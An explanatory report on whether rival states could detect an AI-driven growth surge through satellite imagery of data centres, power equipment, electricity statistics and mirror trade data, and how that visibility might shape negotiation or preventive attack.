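# The visibility of an AI growth surge and the timing of rivals' responses

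## What an AI growth surge is and why its visibility matters

An AI growth surge is sustained growth in one country's output, far above historical rates, that comes from AI and robots doing the work. It would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and machines that can take over most physical work. No country has gone through such a surge, and many economists doubt that any will. If one did, its rivals would probably notice, because a surge would be harder to hide than a secret weapon developed in a few guarded buildings. A state that doubles its factories and power plants has to pour concrete outdoors, string power lines and obtain copper for months or years before the new capacity produces anything.

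It is much less clear what rivals would do with the knowledge. They might use the time to catch up or make a deal, or they might try to wreck the surge while they still can. Much depends on how fast the economy grows compared with how long its rivals take to confirm the surge and then act.

### How output buys labour

In an ordinary economy, firms can reinvest their proceeds in machines, buildings and better technology, but they cannot use them to create more people. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, says labour is probably the only key input that cannot readily be scaled up along with the economy, so population growth limits how fast output can grow. AI that can stand in for workers removes this limit. Firms can buy chips, electricity and robots to do the work of additional people, then spend part of the resulting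 output on more of them.

Whether the loop produces steady or accelerating growth depends on returns to scale. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows this with a standard model in which output is Y = A × K^β. K is the stock of capital, which now includes the AI systems and robots that replace workers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how strongly output responds to capital (with β = 1, twice the capital gives twice the output). Research spending raises A, but with diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find. The US estimate it uses implies that a 1% increase in research input eventually raises A by about 0.32%. The economy therefore has increasing returns if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which requires β to be above 0.68. With β = 1, doubling all the inputs eventually multiplies output by about 2.5.

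Output in such an economy follows dY/dt ∝ Y^c, with c greater than 1, so the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Economists call this path hyperbolic or superexponential. In ordinary exponential growth, c equals 1 and the percentage rate is constant.

The loop can also run fast without new inventions. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu freeze technology and work out how cheap an AI worker has to be for this to happen. They estimate that hardware matching the computation of a human brain cost about $15,000 at the time. At that cost, an economy that invests a fifth of its output, about the share Western countries have historically saved, grows by more than 30% a year. The $15,000 figure is uncertain because nobody knows how much computation a full substitute for a worker needs, and it leaves out robot bodies, which would cost extra.

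Erdil and Besiroglu also use a 30% threshold. They define "explosive growth" as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak, year on year, which is roughly ten times the normal pace in rich countries. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years.

### From directed workers to factories that build factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the physical side of this growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they offer as a rough research note. An industrial explosion is rapid physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. It differs from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

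The first stage is AI-directed human labour. People still do the lifting and welding, while AI systems watch through cameras and phones that the workers wear, advise each worker in real time and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a roughly tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three rough gains: a factor of about 2 from better work by each person, about 3 from better-run firms and about 2 from office workers moving to manual jobs. Much of the increase could happen inside existing buildings, so this may be the least conspicuous stage from above, though it would still require much more steel, power and freight.

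The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Together, the factories can reproduce themselves without human labor by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the stock of robots to double in about a year at the start of this stage. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to make, so doubling might eventually take days or weeks. The evidence for this is an analogy with living things (fruit flies can double their numbers in days, rats in about six weeks), and this stage is by far the most speculative part of the scheme. It also matters least for rivals' responses, since hardly any government could decide on anything in time at such speeds.

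Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, but manufacturers would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. AI chips double their performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double their efficiency in a year or less, while a guess for robots is one doubling every one to four years. This order of events is awkward for a rival because the lead in AI that sets off the surge could exist on servers, largely out of sight, before anyone starts building the factories.

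### The starting point in late 2026, and the economists' doubts

The United States had an AI investment boom in 2026, and its economy grew well, but at a familiar rate. Brown (2026) reported in November, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, that output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. The government had first estimated 3.4% and revised the figure upward partly because of the AI buildout. At 4.3% a year, an economy would double in about sixteen and a half years.

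The investment itself is growing much faster. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). With Oracle added, the five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier (PYMNTS Intelligence, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). Business investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

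None of this is yet the loop in which the output of AI labour pays for more AI labour. The five companies spent $31.8 billion more in that quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. PYMNTS Intelligence cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Money also takes time to turn into capacity. Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief attributed part of a shortfall in the company's quarterly spending to late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers. Robots are further behind. In Forethought's 2025 note, Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever produced, and reported that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double most recently.

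Many economists do not expect explosive growth, even with very capable AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, both around 2030 and around 2050. The economists were also asked to suppose "rapid" progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. In that case, their median forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5%, and the median economist saw a one in ten chance of growth above 7%. Specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave a median of 5.3% for the same case. The economists cited historical base rates, slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and infrastructure bottlenecks. Daron Acemoglu, whose work Karger and colleagues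 summarise, is more sceptical still, calculating that realistic near-term use of AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The sample is small, and participants were on average younger and less published than those invited, though reweighting the answers changed little. The gap is still too wide to be due to sampling. It comes from a disagreement about economics, since Karger and colleagues find that experts differ more over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how soon it will arrive.

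Much of the disagreement is about the tasks that machines do not take over. Suppose that a quarter of all work is essential and only humans can do it. Even if everything else became free and everybody moved to the remaining quarter, output could rise only about fourfold. Spread over ten years, that is about 15% a year, which is extraordinary by past standards but half the threshold for explosive growth. Epoch AI grants that a share of that size could prevent explosive growth if the tasks are strong complements, and it counts regulation and very slow automation among the better objections. It finds the argument from physical limits weaker, since energy use could grow perhaps a thousandfold before such limits bind. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100, but warn against confidence in that number because it applies growth models well outside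 the conditions in which they have been tested. A surge is therefore a possibility to prepare for rather than a forecast. Even a milder surge, at 10% or 15% a year, would be enough to alarm a rival.

### Outgrowing a rival and defeating one

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route to such an advantage is military. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, explores an economic route, in which the leading country grows until it produces more than 99% of world output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

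If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. Under hyperbolic growth, the larger one pulls further ahead even when both follow the same path. Suppose two countries exchange no goods or technology, and one starts at twice the size of the other. By the time the larger has doubled its output, the smaller has grown by a third, and the ratio is three to one. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the ratio is eleven to one. RAND, the American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that this kind of feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer contest it.

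Real countries trade with and copy each other, which makes it harder for one to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could in principle trade among itself and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away, and thinks an AI lead might get it there. Copying is the harder obstacle, because a follower can take apart a robot it has bought, or learn from published results, without repeating the research. To prevent copying, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, which would reduce its income and make its intentions fairly obvious.

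The two routes also leave the losing side in different positions. A state that loses a war to a new weapon may have had no chance to respond, but a state that a rival is outgrowing still has its army, its intelligence services and in some cases its nuclear weapons in the early years, and it can use them before the balance of power shifts. Forethought sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. That question matters a great deal, because the growth route stays peaceful only if every other country does too.

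### What rivals might do with what they see

Attacking a country to stop its economic growth from making it a stronger rival later would be a preventive attack. A pre-emptive attack is one made by a state that believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians dispute how imminent the danger was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. Few people defend preventive war as lawful. The distinction also affects timing, because a state considering pre-emption waits for signs of an attack, such as troop movements or missiles on alert. A state considering a preventive attack needs only a trend and a belief about where it leads, and a growth surge is a trend that rivals can easily see.

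The belief is harder to form, because seeing growth doesn't reveal its purpose. A cooling tower looks the same whether the chips beside it are used to design vaccines or missiles, and a plant that makes robots for farms could presumably make them for an army. Davidson and Hadshar list relief from hunger and disease alongside new military technology among the incentives for an industrial explosion. Purposes can also change, so even a rival that correctly reads a government's aims this year learns little about what a much stronger successor will want.

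There are two opposing expectations about the effects of visibility. The hopeful one is that it removes surprise, the worst feature of an arms race. Factories and power stations take a year or more to build, which gives a rival time to start building too, copy what it can, find allies and trading partners, or open talks while it still has bargaining power. The leading state knows that others are watching, so it has reason to reassure them. A rival that can follow the buildup month by month is also less likely to act on a rumour or a worst-case guess.

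The visibility of a surge could also lead to conflict. A rival that can see the gap widening can estimate when resistance will become useless, and every month of talks leaves it less time to act. Promises from the leader may not help, because of what theorists of war call the commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself today not to exploit the greater power it will have tomorrow. The data centres and power plants that reveal the surge are also potential targets, since they are large, fixed and easy to find. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that the threat of sabotage already deters, or should deter, any bid for dominance through AI. Anticipating this threat, the leader may hurry, disperse its sites or harden them, which would look to a rival much like preparation for war.

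How much warning a rival needs depends on how it plans to respond. A year is ample time to open negotiations but very little time to build a chip industry. A cyberattack or an air strike might take only weeks to prepare. If a rival sees the surge early but cannot match it in time, hostile options may be the only ones it has left. The hopeful view therefore depends on rivals learning a good deal early on from the construction sites and power equipment that become visible first.

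## What satellite images and power equipment reveal

Outsiders already openly measure one part of a possible surge, the data centres that run AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, started the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a free database of such sites, in November 2025. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it began with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. A year later, Epoch AI lists 99 sites that can together draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI used commercial images and public records, so a government with its own spy satellites can presumably do at least as well.

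### Finding a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually start with news stories, company announcements, other databases and social media, then look for the data centres mentioned there in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Madison County, Mississippi. The analysts had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in the county, so they scanned images of it until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they recognised the buildings because they had already identified an Amazon site in Indiana that looked the same.

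From above, a data centre looks like a large, flat warehouse, but the equipment around it helps identify it. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units, rectangular blocks with fans on top, usually have to stand on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A nearby substation takes in high-voltage power from the grid. In the United States the substation is an open grey slab with metal frames and cables, but in China it is often inside its own building.

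In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a trained imagery analyst doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings are too generic. A rival therefore also needs local newspapers and permit offices, at least until it knows where to point its satellites.

### Watching it go up

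An analyst who knows a site's location can follow its construction, which goes in a fairly fixed order. Builders clear the land, lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up the steel frame, and add the roof and cladding. They then install cooling equipment and substations, and the operator switches the site on. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. An analyst needs pixels of about 50 centimetres to identify generators, and about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial firms sell such images for hundreds to several thousand dollars each. A half-finished building can be more informative than a finished one, because its foundations may show where the rows of server racks will go.

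The Federation of American Scientists study compares a company's announcements with dated images of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest builder of data centres in the region, planned 20 halls there of 5 megawatts (MW) each. On 15 October 2024 it announced that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundations should be, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. The company also changed its schedule, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

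The earliest trace of a project can be visible well before anyone can interpret it. One of the Ajman images is from May 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials, but nothing from which an analyst could infer that a data centre was coming.

SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis to the energy industry, makes the same kind of comparison across the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes its findings from a *Financial Times* report of April 2026. SynMax judged that about 40% of sites were at risk of delay, and that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others were likely to be more than three months late. In Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle was due to have a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI ready in the second half of 2026. By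 early April, builders had cleared six plots and started work on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said construction was on schedule. Both sides have a financial interest, since SynMax sells delay forecasts and the companies have investors to reassure, but anyone can buy the images and check how many plots have been cleared.

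Sightline Climate, a data firm, found in February 2026 that up to 11 GW of the capacity announced for that year showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A rival that believed the announcements would have overestimated the buildout. In 2026, satellite images would mostly have reassured rivals rather than alarmed them.

Forecasts based on images have also been too early. In November 2025, Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. By Epoch's latest count, the computing hardware there can draw 676 MW. Epoch adds 20% to 50% for cooling and other overheads, which brings the total to about 0.8 to 1.0 GW, so the site had probably still not passed 1 GW months after the forecast date.

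### From fans to megawatts, chips and dollars

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The analysts then calculate:

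IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing hardware can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch calculates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

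The step to chips requires knowing, or guessing, which chips are inside:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor 1.74 accounts for the rest of the server, the networking and other IT equipment, and Epoch takes it from the design of one Nvidia system. Where a company has not disclosed its chips, the analysts infer them from which companies were buying which chips at the time, and assume that chips go into use about three months after sale. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed. Epoch estimates cost at a flat $38 billion per GW of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities.

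Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), illustrates each step from counting equipment to estimating cost. In September 2025 Epoch AI counted 121 chillers there and judged that they could support 200 MW. Nvidia rates its GB200 chips at up to 1,200 watts each, so the formula gives about 96,000 chips. On paper, each matches roughly two and a half H100s, which makes about 240,000 H100-equivalents, and the flat rate gives a cost of $7.6 billion. The company's stock market filing lists the first cluster as approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW, which Epoch AI matches to the state of the site that October. The chiller-based estimate of the number of chips is about 13% too low, which is good for a method based on counting visible equipment, but the error would have been much larger if the calculation had assumed the wrong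 chip.

Epoch reports that, across all sites, four in five of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also reports that the model's results were between 77% and 118% of reference values, but the analysts had tuned the model on some of the same data, so this narrower range probably understates the model's error. In theory the error could reach a factor of two, because the amount of heat a cooling unit removes depends on how the operator runs it.

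Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips run hotter. It also checks its results against other evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

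Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, an error of a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. If the model errs in the same direction each time, most of the error also cancels out when an analyst compares two images of the same site. A rival can therefore use much rougher estimates to tell whether capacity is doubling than to tell exactly how much there is.

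### Turbines and substations at Colossus

Examining power equipment is a second way to estimate a site's size. The Federation of American Scientists study uses this method on the first Colossus, xAI's older data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation and the spot for a new 150 MW one. A satellite image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as big as the new one, which suggests another 150 MW. This matches the utility's announcement in May that xAI had asked for an additional 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. So the answer was already public, and the estimate depended on the utility's label for a similar-sized substation nearby.

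Epoch's estimates for the same site, based on cooling, ran from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls inside that range, but the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. Epoch's later, firmer estimates put the site at 268 MW in October 2025 and 340 MW from November, when it expected the third substation to start supplying power. Anthropic gave a figure of more than 300 MW in May 2026, when it agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity. In the meantime, xAI had added large cooling towers and, by February 2026, had disconnected or removed every air-cooled chiller. Anyone who counted both sets of equipment partway through this change could have badly overestimated the site's power capacity.

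Gas turbines are easier to count because they have round exhaust stacks and stand in rows, all facing the same way. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. By July it had won approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. According to the study, a satellite could have detected the extra turbines too. The flight took place because people in Memphis were worried about the turbines and knew where to look.

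Turbines matter to a rival because they let a site start operating before the grid connection is ready. They are also scarce. Tom's Hardware reports delivery dates of 2028 to 2030 for some orders placed in 2025. A country that wanted a sudden jump in on-site generation would therefore have to wait for turbines or build new factories to make them.

### Telling whether a site is running

A finished data centre building may still be empty, so analysts look for small signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records such signs at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was structurally complete by February 2025. Epoch counts it as operational from June 2025, because an image from that month shows coloured blurs over some of the cooling fans. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so the blurs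 indicate that the blades were turning. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above some of the cooling towers, and two months later another building had blurred fans and cars parked in front. By August 2026 Epoch counted three buildings as operational, with 170 MW of IT power.

Epoch has seven high-resolution images of Horinger over nearly three years, so any of these dates could be some months late. A government could order images far more often, but clouds would still block some of them. A turning fan also shows only that the cooling is on, not how heavily the chips are being used.

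Thermal sensors could help because they detect heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones to judge whether a site has started up. Most thermal images from satellites have been too coarse to distinguish individual pieces of equipment, but the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists study reports no tests of thermal imaging and leaves it to future research. Heat would show that a site is using power, and perhaps roughly how much, though weather and building design would make it harder to convert heat readings to megawatts.

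### The chips and their work stay out of sight

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking how that computing power spreads, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from a picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, images cannot show chips or anything else indoors, but they are still valuable for checking construction independently and roughly estimating a site's capacity.

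Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power, because Epoch's estimates have come close where it could check them. Their point about chips is strong, and Epoch's own numbers for China support it. Horinger and an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, Hebei, have almost the same IT power, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts the Alibaba site's computing capacity at well under half of Horinger's. Epoch thinks the Alibaba site runs on Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. A third site, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, probably uses Huawei chips.

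| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

By these estimates, a megawatt in Abilene supports more than six times as much computing as one in Zhangbei. The difference comes from what analysts believe about the chips at each site, based on sales data and company statements. If China secretly obtained better chips and installed them in existing buildings, its computing capacity could rise severalfold while the satellite images stayed much the same. Epoch's cost figures have a related weakness, because Epoch applies the same $38 billion per GW to Chinese sites whatever chips they use.

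It is even harder to tell what the chips are doing, or for whom. Epoch lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab, but labels both "speculative". When Anthropic took over the capacity of the first Colossus, computing power passed from one AI developer to another through a contract, without any need to move cooling towers.

### Robot factories, mines and chip plants

In an industrial explosion, factories and mines would matter more than data centres, but the methods for monitoring them are much less developed. High-resolution images of an ordinary industrial site show buildings, fences, entrances, roads, vehicles and changes to the terrain. An analyst can use them to measure how much floor space a country is adding. Output is harder to estimate, because a factory has no obvious counterpart to a data centre's cooling tower, which sits outdoors and whose size tracks the work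 going on inside.

Robot factories would probably be the hardest to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists study treats a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it as a likely warehouse, and a robot factory could easily look like that. It could also look like a refrigerator factory. Parked cars, one of the signs Epoch used at Horinger, would be scarce at a fully automated plant. A busy loading yard beside an empty car park might be a clue, though a warehouse full of robots would look the same.

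Chip plants should be easier to spot. They are few and very expensive, and they need ultrapure water, special gases and a steady supply of power, so tanks, pipework and substations surround the main hall. An analyst could date the construction and estimate the floor area, but would not know the share of working chips on each wafer, which strongly affects a plant's output.

Open-pit mines change the landscape over kilometres, and even free satellite images at 10-metre resolution show pits and waste ponds spreading. The images reveal little about how much metal is in the rock, and underground mines leave fewer traces.

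For all three, the rate of construction across a country may be a better signal than any single building. A country that doubled its factories in a year or two would clear land and put up buildings far faster than normal, and an analyst could measure that without knowing what each building was for. This measure would miss the stage in which AI directs human workers inside existing factories.

### How much of China the open sources cover

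Epoch estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in early November 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. The coverage is very uneven. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, while three sites were Chinese when the database had 86. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch's data, notes that this small number reflects what open sources can verify and doesn't show where companies are building. Epoch also leaves out the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications in its older database of chip clusters.

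Much of the gap comes from differences in public records. In the United States, a company that installs diesel generators or gas turbines normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list every generator and include a site plan. Local governments put many of these documents online, utilities announce new connections, and companies tell investors how many chips they have. Fewer such records exist for Chinese sites, so analysts have to rely more on the images. There are some, however. A local government notice helped Epoch date the next building at Horinger, and VNET announced its signing ceremony at Ulanqab just as land clearing began.

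This makes an American surge easier to follow from abroad than a Chinese one, at least with public information. It also means the United States could make its surge harder to follow by closing its permit files to the public, even if the buildings stayed visible.

More effort would narrow the gap. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells its data to companies and uses satellite images in its model. Baxtel, a data-centre directory, reported in October 2026 that SemiAnalysis had examined 1,000 data centres for a study of China and found more than 24 GW of capacity in operation, with another 20 GW in the pipeline. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have 560 MW of IT power, a little over 2% of the capacity in operation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the SemiAnalysis total appears to include data centres that do ordinary computing. Even so, a private firm counted far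 more Chinese capacity than the public database contains, and Chinese and American intelligence agencies have larger budgets than either.

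## What electricity, trade and output statistics reveal

National statistics include data centres and factories that analysts have not found in satellite images, because a site adds to its country's electricity use whether or not outsiders know it exists. But national totals combine all activity and come out weeks or months late, and the government that publishes them may have reasons to distort them. Outsiders therefore have to check one kind of figure against another.

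### Electricity use and new power plants

China publishes its power statistics quickly. The National Energy Administration's monthly release on electricity use, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), came out on 23 November and covers January to October. China used 8,944 terawatt-hours (TWh) in those ten months, 3.7% more than a year earlier, and 870.9 TWh in October alone, up 1.6%. Mysteel's *China's Oct electricity use rises at fastest pace this year* (2025) gives the first published figure for October 2025 as 857.2 TWh. Adding 1.6% to that gives 870.9 TWh, so the agency has evidently not revised the October 2025 figure.

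The release lists internet data services separately. They used 89.2 TWh, up 40.8%, which is 1.0% of the national total. Their growth accounts for about 0.3 of the 3.7 percentage points of growth in national use, and electric vehicle charging added about twice as much. Weather can have a larger effect than either. Household use fell by about 7 TWh in October, nearly three times the increase in data services, mainly because October 2025 had been exceptionally hot.

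The data-services line in China's electricity statistics probably misses many data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 415 TWh worldwide in 2024, a quarter of it in China, or about 104 TWh. The data-services line showed an annual rate of only about 76 TWh in 2025. Banks, phone companies and ministries with their own data centres presumably report the power under other headings.

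Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world's total use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, reports a competing estimate of nearly 2%. The world total is also uncertain. The IEA's previous outlook put it at 28,200 TWh for the same year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, and the 400 TWh difference is almost as large as the consumption of all the world's data centres.

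Forecasts are not a reliable baseline either. In July 2026 the IEA expected Chinese electricity demand to grow by 5.5% that year, and Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) cites an industry forecast of 5% to 6%. For full-year growth to reach 5.5%, consumption in November and December would have to rise by about 14%. Growth in the first ten months fell short of the forecast by about six times the contribution of data services.

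New power plants are an earlier sign of a surge than electricity consumption, but they can mislead. Chinese generating capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, up 10.9% in a year, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The increase was about 410 GW, twenty times what all the sites in Epoch AI's database can draw. About three quarters of it was solar and wind power, which produces less electricity per gigawatt than a coal or nuclear plant running steadily. Average use of the country's generating equipment from January to October was 214 hours lower than in the same months of 2025. Some of that fall may reflect idle plants, which could supply electricity for a surge before anyone built new ones.

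Two official series can also differ. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) links to a national statistics bureau figure of 1.8% for growth in electricity generation over the same ten months, about half the growth in consumption. The bureau publishes its data about two weeks after the month ends, but the National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in October 2025* (2025) indicates that the data cover only firms above a set size, so they probably leave out many small solar installations. An analyst who didn't know this might mistake the gap for evidence of false reporting.

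### How a fast-growing sector hides in a national total

The Chinese data-services line is a real example of a general problem. Suppose an economy starts with an output of 100, of which an AI sector makes up 1%. The AI sector doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI sector at year's end | Added by AI sector | Whole economy at year's end | Growth of whole economy |
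|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 103.0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 107.0 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 113.1 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 123.2 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 141.3 | 14.7% |

The sector adds 1 percentage point to growth in the first year, and in the fourth year it adds an amount equal to 8% of the economy's initial output. For the first two years, total growth stays below the 4.3% annual rate that the United States reported for the third quarter of 2026. By the time total growth looks extraordinary, the sector is eight to sixteen times its original size. A rival with separate figures for the sector would see it double in the first year.

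Falling prices could hide the sector for much longer. Many statistical offices regularly update the prices they use to add up different goods, so each unit of a good counts for less as it gets cheaper. If the price of AI work halved each time its quantity doubled, the sector's share of spending would stay at 1%, and it would add only about 1 point to measured growth each year, no matter how much work the machines did.

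Growth that falls short of doubling also takes longer to show. If electricity use by Chinese data services kept growing at 40.8% a year and other use kept growing at its present pace, data services would take seven or eight years to add 3 percentage points to growth in national electricity use.

### Trade figures from the other side of the border

Every import is also another country's export, so an outsider can often estimate a country's trade from its partners' records, which economists call mirror data. This method had a large test when Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after invading Ukraine in 2022. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, the latest breakdown by partner and product available in April 2023 was still for January 2022. The *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) from Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, fills much of the gap with data from 38 countries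 that accounted for 80% of Russia's exports and imports.

Mirror data from Russia's trading partners were good enough to show large changes in its trade. *Russian export earnings start to decline, recovery in imports continues* (2022), from the Bank of Finland's institute BOFIT, found that the value of Russian exports rose in the spring despite the war and then apparently began to fall. wiiw's *Russia is shifting its foreign trade massively towards China* reports that the European Union's share of Russia's goods exports had dropped from almost half to 8% by mid-2025.

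Trade statistics are less reliable for particular goods. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that traders blend Russian oil with other kinds and that importers then list it under a different name. A mismatch between two countries' records also does not prove deception. Rodichev and Zinyakov (2026), in *Dynamics of Discrepancies in Russia's Foreign Trade Data*, attribute such gaps partly to manipulated customs and tax reports, but also to trade costs and changes in shipping routes.

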